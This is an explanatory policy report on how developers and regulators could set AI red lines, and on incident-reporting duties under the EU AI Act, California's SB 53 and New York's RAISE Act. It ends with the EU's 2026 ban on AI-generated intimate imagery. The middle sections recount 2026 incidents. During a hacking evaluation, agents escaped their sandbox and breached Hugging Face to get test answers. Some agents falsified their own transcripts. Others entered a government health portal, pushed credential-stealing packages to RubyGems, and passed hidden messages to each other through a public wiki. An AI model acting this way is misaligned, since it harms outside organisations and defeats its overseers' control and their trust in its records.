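# How AI developers and regulators can jointly set red lines for acceptable AI development

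## What does it mean for developers and regulators to set a red line together?

In AI governance, a red line is a limit on what AI systems may do, or on what people may use or develop them for, that no expected benefit can override. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces AI red lines to arms control, international humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints. The arms control treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines rest on the claim that some risks call for prohibition, however well somebody promises to manage them.

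Most of the current debate concerns general-purpose models, which one company trains and many people then use in ways nobody listed in advance. Developers, the companies that train the most advanced of these models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), usually learn what a new model can do before outsiders do. Regulators, the public bodies that make or enforce binding rules, can forbid things but often learn late what they may need to forbid. One proposal therefore has developers report the risks they see emerging and regulators name the parts of human life that need protection, and uses both to set the red lines.

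A red line deliberately leaves no room for judgement in individual cases. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a former researcher at a frontier AI company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed limit will sometimes block something harmless, but it also prevents people from arguing their way to an exception when one would be profitable.

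### Limits on use, on behaviour and on development

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors, divides red lines into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours. Limits on use apply to people. For example, the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, restricts how people may use AI video surveillance, and anyone who exceeds those limits breaks the law, even though the cameras and the model may be capable of more. Limits on behaviour apply to the AI system itself, whatever anyone asks of it. The paper's example is an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that must not spy on people through webcams, even where spying would help it with a legitimate request.

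Whether a red line limits how people use a system or how the system behaves affects when an authority can step in. Penalties for misuse come after the misuse. For limits on behaviour, a regulator can also set requirements before release, as aviation and nuclear authorities do. It might require a licence or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, asks developers to show that a behavioural limit holds even against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The essay estimated that developers probably could not show this for many current language models.

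A limit on development applies earlier still, to what a company may train. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how outsiders could check compliance with such rules, considers a hypothetical restriction on large models specialised for military purposes. A treaty might express it as a limit on training data, such as data about weapons. The study also notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for a narrow military application, so a rule about large models would not cover such systems.

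A red line could also limit automated AI research, in which AI systems work on improving AI. The researchers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* were split over whether red lines would govern it effectively, and even supporters saw problems. One participant said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it tracks the danger that prompted it. Another worried that a line drawn too early would hold back beneficial work.

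### Two neighbouring terms

People often confuse red lines with risk tolerances and capability thresholds. A risk tolerance is the greatest likelihood of a stated harm that someone accepts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American aviation, which it calls a risk threshold: the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is a measured level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop, such as the ability to give someone working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. The matching red line is a blunter rule that no AI system may help anyone acquire a biological weapon.

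No test can show that an AI system has zero probability of doing something forbidden, so a red line on behaviour needs a tolerance that states how sure the developer must be that the system will not cross it. British nuclear regulation uses a similar approach. A risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. A risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

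As Koessler and colleagues point out, guidance to ignore benefits when risk is above the unacceptable level seems to be about applying a limit. Whoever sets the limit should weigh the benefits beforehand. An engineer deciding whether to release a model must treat a red line as absolute, but the people who set it had to decide which benefits were worth giving up, so it matters who they are.

### The exchange in four steps

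To illustrate how the exchange between a developer and a regulator would go, suppose the developer's tests show that a new model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs water systems.

1. The developer sends the authorities an emerging-risk report, which is information about a dangerous capability or behaviour, whether or not any harm has occurred.
2. A public authority says which protected area the risk touches. A protected area is a part of human life that public authority shields from a given kind of AI harm, and here it would be bodily safety, since people drink the water. The authority also says how much risk is tolerable. Koessler and her co-authors offer a form for such a statement: the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. The authority fills in both numbers.
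3. Developer and authority together turn the statement into a limit that someone can test. They settle which tasks the model gets, with what tools, which result counts as crossing the line, and what the developer must then do.
4. Later reports, including reports of near misses, show whether the limit sits in the right place or needs revision.

Because a red line is non-negotiable, revisions should mostly change the test for whether a model has crossed it. If attackers manage with a weaker model what the test assumed only a stronger one could do, developers and regulators lower the test's threshold and leave the prohibition on wrecking water systems as it was. If the regulator accepted more risk because the developer found the limit hard to meet, it would weaken the red line itself. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that the right level of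 safety depends primarily on what humanity needs for its protection, rather than on developers' ability to comply.

That essay also sets a stricter order. Policymakers, regulators and experts draw the boundary, and developers must then either prove that their systems stay inside it or redesign them. The four-step exchange involves developers earlier, through their reports and the design of the test. Whether that is wise depends on how much developers know that others do not.

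### Why divide the work this way

Russell and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum want a red line to be clear enough to measure, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere. They admit that some of their own candidates fall short. "No advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user intends and already knows. "No discriminatory actions" is hard to make the same everywhere because legally protected groups vary by jurisdiction. A developer's test data could help a good deal with the weapons problem, but not with deciding whom a society should protect from discrimination.

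The reason to involve developers is that they know things about their models that regulators don't. Companies use their most capable models internally for research and development before releasing them to the public. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), dangerous behaviours often first appear during this internal use, which no outside documentation requirements cover. A regulator who waits for the public release therefore misses the earliest evidence of these behaviours.

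Developers, however, have only part of the relevant information. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on society's weak points and on the number, abilities and aims of malicious actors. Neither can estimate the risk of an attack well using only its own information. The businesses that build products on a model also observe effects in the world that the developer never sees, so developers are more likely to be the first to see a model's capabilities than the harm it causes.

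The case for public authority rests on who has the right to decide how much risk the public bears. In an example from the same paper, a company that releases a model might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the model's help. The company earns revenue from a risk that falls on strangers. Companies also have strong incentives to judge an estimated risk acceptable once they have spent heavily on building the model, which is a reason for someone else to set the acceptable level in advance.

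Engineering cannot determine the acceptable level of risk either. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the annual likelihood that different industries and jurisdictions accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. Some of that difference reflects different hazards, but much of it must reflect how much risk people are willing to accept, and a company has no special standing to decide that for them. According to CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. Global Partners Digital (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from human rights. It argues that practices that nobody can show to be necessary, proportionate and lawful already call for restriction, and that red lines apply the same reasoning to AI.

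The practical objection is that regulators have the legitimacy to set red lines but may lack the capacity. Disclosure rules assume that regulators can interpret what developers send them and have the legal power to act on it, and The Future Society judges that both assumptions rarely hold in practice. Government AI safety institutes have much of the technical skill but no enforcement powers, and they depend on companies to give them access to models voluntarily. A fixed risk tolerance also gives a company a reason to understate its risks, so a regulator may have to produce its own estimates. These are serious problems for the exchange as it would run today, but they seem easier to fix than companies' lack of legitimacy, because a regulator can hire people who understand test reports, while a company cannot acquire the right to decide for everyone else.

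### A limit from one side only

Companies do set limits by themselves. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises an organisation to adopt its own thresholds of unacceptable risk, beyond which it would neither develop nor deploy a system. Such a limit can draw on everything the company knows, but the company can also change it, and it may not be a red line at all. Google's 2018 AI principles said that where there was a material risk of harm, the company would proceed "only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". Under that wording, Google could proceed despite the risk if it judged the benefits large enough.

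Regulators could check whether companies keep to the limits in their own safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers state their capability thresholds and what they will do when a model reaches each one. This would add outside oversight, but companies would still decide how much risk to accept.

A ban that a state passes alone binds every company, including those that oppose it. Lawmakers can ban some uses without developers' help. For example, they can describe social scoring, which the EU AI Act prohibits, without seeing any test results. Capabilities are harder to ban without that help. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the jurisdictions with prohibitions on general-purpose AI mostly prohibit uses, whereas the international debate on red lines is largely about what models can do. This may be because legislators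 lack developers' knowledge, or simply because bans on uses are easier to write.

### The Athens Roundtable on limits and incidents

The link between limits and later evidence was a theme of the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, held in London on 4 December 2025. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, ran two closed sessions there. In one, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines. They came from government, civil society, academia and industry, including frontier AI companies. In the other, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed serious incidents.

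The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes red lines as limits and incident monitoring as the source of the evidence people need to identify, refine and enforce them. An incident shows that a risk is real, which makes governments more willing to act. Repeated near misses can be a sign that systems are approaching a limit. Nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do, so patterns of incidents can also reveal where a limit is missing.

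This account comes from the organiser, The Future Society, which advocates for red lines and co-launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement. The experts mainly contributed a list of possible red lines across seven domains of risk, from manipulation to nuclear escalation. The list does not record a consensus; The Future Society describes the entries as ideas that came up and gathered notable support. Because the session was off the record, readers cannot tell which participants backed which ideas.

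Setting limits in response to incidents works best for harms that first appear on a small scale. If a harm is irreversible, the first full incident comes too late to help set the limit, so the evidence has to come from tests and near misses. In the session on incidents, some participants wanted companies to anticipate plausible incidents and plan for them before deployment. Others replied that such requirements are speculative, burdensome, and hard to defend politically once opponents call them overreach.

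## What do developers report about emerging risks, and to whom?

A developer can report harm that has already happened, a near miss, or a dangerous capability found in its own tests. The earlier example of a model that can find and exploit flaws in the software of water systems illustrates all three. If criminals use the model to shut down a treatment plant, that is harm. If an operator spots the intruders and cuts them off in time, it is a near miss. If only the developer's testers have seen the model exploit such flaws, it is a dangerous capability that has not yet had any effect outside the company. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat these as stages of one process, in which a hazard inside a system becomes a dangerous situation once the system meets the outside world, and that situation leads to a near miss or to harm.

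The reporting laws on the books in 2026 mostly cover harm, although a regulator needs near misses and test results to act in time.

### The European duty

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents. They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a harm listed in the Act, such as a death.

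The Act gives no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. It is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed it. A law firm's summary, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, gives these deadlines:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
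- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

A developer reports an incident involving infrastructure or deaths once it reasonably suspects that the model was a cause. It then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

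In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports. In the first report, the developer gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence that it was involved, what the company has done, and what it recommends the authorities do. The developer also notes anything it doesn't know yet. Later it adds a root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed, and any patterns from its monitoring that may be connected, such as data on near misses.

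The AI Office therefore learns about near misses mainly as background to an incident serious enough to report. Developers that have signed the Code separately report their evaluation results to the AI Office. They must test the model in a way that draws out as much of its ability as possible.

Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Act requires the Commission to keep information confidential, though the Commission may share it with governments outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, it can also fine developers for supplying incomplete information.

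Article 73 of the Act sets a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools that sort job applicants. These providers report to national market surveillance authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as partly an early warning system. Early warning is a good aim for general-purpose models too, but a definition based on harm is poorly suited to it.

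### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically. Four kinds of event qualify:

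- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- the developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

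Only the last of these can apply before anyone is hurt. The report can contain as little as the date of the event, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description.

The public doesn't see these reports, only an annual aggregate. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, exempts the reports from California's public records law. State officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. TensorFeed puts the penalty at up to $1 million per violation, which the state's attorney general enforces.

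Under SB 53, large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries can reveal a dangerous capability before any incident occurs, but each developer decides which assessments to carry out.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report, according to FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, she announced an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's, but it applies to the same narrow set of events.

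### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 a case arose that these laws were not written for. According to OpenAI's first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026), the company was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test.

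- Late May: a team inside OpenAI notices that models in testing are reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raises another alert. On-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop.
- 9 July: the incident is under way inside OpenAI's network. On the same day OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to the public.
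- 11 July: the agents attack Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face ends the attack two days after detecting it.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the breach. It has told law enforcement but does not know who attacked it, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts.
- 19 and 20 July: OpenAI detects the activity and tells Hugging Face, by the dates in its own technical report. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, also counts roughly ten days from the intrusion.
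- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public. A spokesperson says the company has communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.
- 26 August: OpenAI publishes its technical report, which acknowledges that earlier signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI also reported the breach to the AI Office. If the Code's five-day reporting period ran from the breach's detection on 19 July, the report was due by 24 July.

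The victim found the attack and made it public before OpenAI had connected it to its own test. Yet people at OpenAI had seen the warning signs about six weeks before the attack. No law clearly required them to report the May escape or the June alert to anyone, because neither had yet caused a harm listed in the laws. A regulator who knew about them could have asked why the test was still running.

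California's law may not have required OpenAI to report the breach. Nobody died or was injured, so only the deception category could apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's view that the exclusion doesn't apply seems closer to the wording, because it covers tests designed to elicit deception and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. In July, they also doubted whether the models had deceived OpenAI at all or had just used every available means to finish the task. Investigators have since found that some agents falsified their own transcripts, which makes deception easier to argue. The hardest requirement to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk, since the breach caused limited monetary harm and nothing close to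 mass casualties.

Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer often can't know whether an event shows increased risk until somebody has investigated it. A report is supposed to prompt the investigation, but under this definition the developer needs the results before it knows whether to report.

### How such events can escape the European duty

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Institute for Law & AI), Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue that OpenAI's report to the AI Office was partly a matter of luck, so it may not show that Europe's law works.

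One problem is that legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems, meaning products set up for a particular use, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public evidence points to a sufficiently serious infringement of fundamental rights. The only remaining criterion is serious harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects. So the Act, read literally, did not require a report.

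The Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines that, like the Code, count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. One of the guidelines' examples is a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment, which suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. Bastians and Herbosch find this reading persuasive because incident reporting is meant to inform regulators about systemic risks. But neither document binds the courts or defines what makes a breach serious.

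The other problem is that the Act generally applies to models placed on the EU market. The model chiefly responsible for the breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters reads Article 2(8) of the Act as exempting tests done before a model reaches the market. Other lawyers argue that a model intended for the market must comply from the start of its development, and that only enforcement must wait until launch. Even under that reading, the Act would not cover a model that nobody plans to put on the market.

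GPT-5.6 Sol, though, had gone on sale two days before the attack. Bastians and Herbosch think its involvement most naturally triggered the duty to report, and that the report then had to cover the internal model too, since a report that omitted the model mainly responsible would hardly be relevant information. OpenAI's duty may therefore have depended on the release date of the model that played the smaller part. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report anything to the AI Office.

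The European Commission seems unwilling to rely on developers' voluntary accounts of incidents. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which relays that report, the Commission had found the companies' accounts insufficient and wanted details of their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. In one Commission official's view, the AI Act can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. When the inquiry became public, the Commission had not established a violation or imposed a penalty.

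### Incidents that surfaced late

Hugging Face at least noticed that someone was attacking it. In the Australian Medicare case, OpenAI's agents gained access to a government health portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access and at least ten days after finding out. LawAI notes that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach to the AI Office. Even a prompt report to the EU or Californian authorities might not have helped Australia, because the EU Act and SB 53 require developers to report to the regulator and set no deadline for telling the organisation that the agents broke into.

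Outsiders brought two other incidents to light. In May, according to LawAI, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Independent researchers published the story in September. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had filed no formal incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

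The other case involved DseWiki, a German wiki for developers. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents used it to leave results and hints for one another, and some probed the site for security flaws. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reported that four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, and Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks.

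News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the EU. The Next Web wrote that it had, and Euractiv later wrote that it had not. In remarks quoted by ABC Color, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that an incident report had arrived, but he did not name the incident and would not say when the report came. He may have been talking about the report on Hugging Face. Confidentiality can thus leave outsiders unable to tell which event a developer reported or whether it did so on time.

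The wiki case also doesn't fit the Code's categories well. The agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so no deadline obviously applied. But a regulator would surely want to know about agents that pass messages to one another on a public website without their operators' knowledge.

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. A misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing. Three companies disclosed such events within weeks, which may mean that the events are common or that one public scandal made the other companies check.

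### Proposals for wider reporting

Before these cases, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Noam Kolt and co-authors, 2024) proposed that developers report more than accidents, by sharing safety-critical information with government, other companies and civil society. Developers could then manage their risks better, and policymakers could write more precise rules.

To learn how to build a system that collects such information, Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. They identified seven choices its designers must make: what the system is for, who sends and receives the reports, which types of incident count, how far a risk must have developed to count, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does afterwards.

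The purpose of a reporting system matters most because it affects the other design choices. A system can help people learn from mistakes or hold someone responsible for them. Wei and Heim found few systems that do both, though it is possible in theory. A company that expects a fine will be reluctant to volunteer a near miss. They suggest building separate systems, perhaps a voluntary one for learning and another that lets the public report harm and triggers audits.

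They also argue for collecting reports from more people. With pesticides, for example, farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories all report to the authorities, because no single group sees all of the harm. No single group sees all of the harm from AI either. Researchers who had no duty to report anything brought the RubyGems and wiki cases to light.

LawAI has more specific proposals for SB 53. An executive order directs California's agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a new definition of a critical safety incident that covers loss of control. LawAI would base the definition on observable events instead of judgements about catastrophic risk. A developer would have to report when a model gets around its controls, when a model carries out a cyberattack by itself, or when somebody gains unauthorised access to unreleased weights, whether or not harm results.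 Under that definition, OpenAI would have had to report the escape that its staff noticed in late May.

LawAI would also apply the duty to all of a developer's foundation models. SB 53 covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and public data does not confirm whether the prototype in the Hugging Face breach exceeded that threshold. Developers would report near misses and anything else they consider important to public safety. They would replace the current summaries with a fuller quarterly risk report, and update it within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially. The Office of Emergency Services, which currently cannot require a follow-up report, could demand records and testimony and send confidential alerts to other developers with the same weakness.

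Wider reporting duties mean more paperwork for both companies and the office that reads their reports. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, refers to 80 known incidents at OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena would limit this burden with periodic reports for most events and a short initial notice where a full one would interfere with the response. That seems a fair trade, since a company that already tracks sandbox escapes can compile a quarterly list with little work, and the list shows whether escapes are becoming more frequent.

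### Why a developer might not look

A duty to report risks can discourage companies from looking for them. The quarterly summaries under SB 53 cover only the assessments developers choose to carry out, so a company that examines its internal models less thoroughly has less to report to the state. Arnold and Llerena argue more generally that if a risk assessment triggers the duty to report, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, companies have an incentive to skip it or do it badly.

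Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Anthropic searched its old test runs, published what it found, and by October was under the same EU inquiry as OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the summer, and 15 states told it to preserve its documents. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major lab has identified.

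California may well be right to sue. Hugging Face did nothing to deserve the attack, and OpenAI's staff had seen warnings. But another developer's lawyers could wrongly conclude from the case that it's safer not to know about risks.

The law can require companies to look for risks. LawAI proposes adding a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that companies could no longer use ignorance as a defence. Minimum standards for risk assessments would have a similar effect. The law can also reduce the downsides of reporting, as it does in aviation.

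### What aviation does, and where AI differs

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for America's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe their mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot breaks a rule inadvertently and sends in a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, even if it learns of the violation from another source. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

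The design addresses the fear of punishment by having the regulator give up some penalties in exchange for information it would otherwise never see. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of employees. They also cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which is impressive coverage, though such collisions are easy to admit to.

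LawAI suggests a similar safe harbour for AI developers. As a softer alternative, it suggests that the AI Office treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring rather than sanctioning them. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this protection is much weaker because the developer can still be punished for the incident itself.

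The comparison with aviation is imperfect. Pilots are on board the plane, so they have a personal reason to want faults fixed, whereas a developer's mistakes often harm strangers. Pilots also worry mainly about their licences, while a company worries about lawsuits, customers and the release date of its next model. A promise from one regulator doesn't remove those worries. For example, even if the AI Office had granted OpenAI complete immunity, California could still have sued.

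Anonymity is also harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so a report without a name could come from any of them. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a detailed account of a model escaping its sandbox would probably identify the company to anyone in the industry.

Developers also can't report incidents they haven't noticed, even if they are promised leniency. A pilot who nearly hits another plane usually knows it, but OpenAI didn't learn until August that its agents had been inside an Australian government portal in June.

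Aviation's reporting system may suit AI companies' employees better than the companies themselves. The engineer on call on 27 June in the Hugging Face case was the person most like a pilot, having seen the alert and had to judge whether it mattered. SB 53 already protects employees who raise concerns. A confidential channel for near misses, run by a body that cannot punish anyone, would let such an engineer report a doubt that falls well short of an accusation.

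Full amnesty for companies that report violations would weaken red lines. A developer could cross one and escape any penalty by reporting it promptly, so its only obligation would be to report. A regulator could instead protect reports of near misses and of capabilities found in testing, and reserve penalties for harm and concealment. Developers would then gain most by reporting early, while the red line could still prevent harm.

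## How do regulators name the areas of human life to be protected?

Developers' reports can show a public authority what a model can do. Someone must still decide which areas of human life to protect from it and name them in words precise enough for a court to apply. In the EU, legislators made most of these decisions when they wrote the AI Act, and regulators interpret and enforce them. The Act identifies the protected areas by banning particular practices in Article 5 and listing kinds of harm in Article 3(49).

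### Banning a practice

Article 5 of the EU AI Act originally banned eight practices, and those bans have applied since February 2025. The reasons for them are mostly in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act.

| Banned practice | Interest that the ban protects |
|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | Free choice |
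| Exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way | Free choice of people who are easier to exploit |
| Social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life | Dignity and equal treatment |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Presumption of innocence |
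| Collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases | Privacy |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Privacy and fair treatment of people who can't easily refuse |
| Using biometric data to deduce such things as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation | Private life and freedom from discrimination |
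| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with listed exceptions | Privacy and freedom of assembly |

Legislators wrote most of these bans narrowly. Police may still use live facial recognition to search for a kidnapping victim, for example. Article 5 bans employers from using AI to read emotions on workers' faces but doesn't stop shops from doing it to customers, although other rules apply.

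*The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) calls the protection of fundamental rights a good starting point for AI prohibitions, and Article 5 starts there. None of its eight bans deals with a model that escapes its developer's control or helps somebody build a weapon.

### Listing harms

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident, the kind of event that developers must report, by its results:

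- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

With this technique, legislators don't have to foresee how the harm will come about. No ban in Article 5 covers the earlier example of a model that can exploit flaws in water-system software. But if somebody used that model to wreck a treatment plant, the damage would count under Article 3(49) whatever method they had chosen. Conversely, a school that runs emotion recognition on its pupils breaks Article 5 even if no pupil is harmed.

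A list of harms applies only after the damage is done, so to turn it into red lines, legislators have to identify the conduct that causes each harm. The EU did this in 2026 for AI-generated sexual images.

### How the EU banned AI-generated intimate imagery

The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* calls them the first expansion of Article 5 since legislators adopted the Act.

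Press accounts trace the bans to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. For a short time, users could have Grok make sexualised images of real people. One showed Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays reporting by Politico. In early 2026, the European Commission and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened formal investigations.

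The official reasons are more general. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, legislators point to the "deployment and widespread use" of such systems since 2024 and the spread of "nudification" apps. They call the images a form of sexual violence, mainly against women, and name the interests at stake, including dignity, privacy and the rights of the child. The Grok scandal probably explains the timing, but the recitals don't name a company, cite an investigation or suggest that legislators relied on the investigators' findings.

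Existing law had left a gap. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, explains that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, mainly deals with how such images spread. National laws against digital sexual violence vary widely. A ban in the AI Act would apply to the companies that supply the tools.

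The text moved quickly:

- 19 November 2025: the Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. The proposal contains no ban on intimate imagery.
- 13 March 2026: the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adds bans on intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, as Niestadt (2026), in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, recounts.
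- 18 March: two committees of the European Parliament propose their own ban on sexual and intimate content without consent. The full Parliament later backs its version of the bill by 569 votes to 45.
- 7 May: negotiators for the Council and Parliament reach a provisional deal.
- 16 June: Parliament approves the bill by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.
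- 8 July: the presidents of both institutions sign it, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) records.
- 27 July: the regulation enters into force.
- 2 December: the bans begin to apply.

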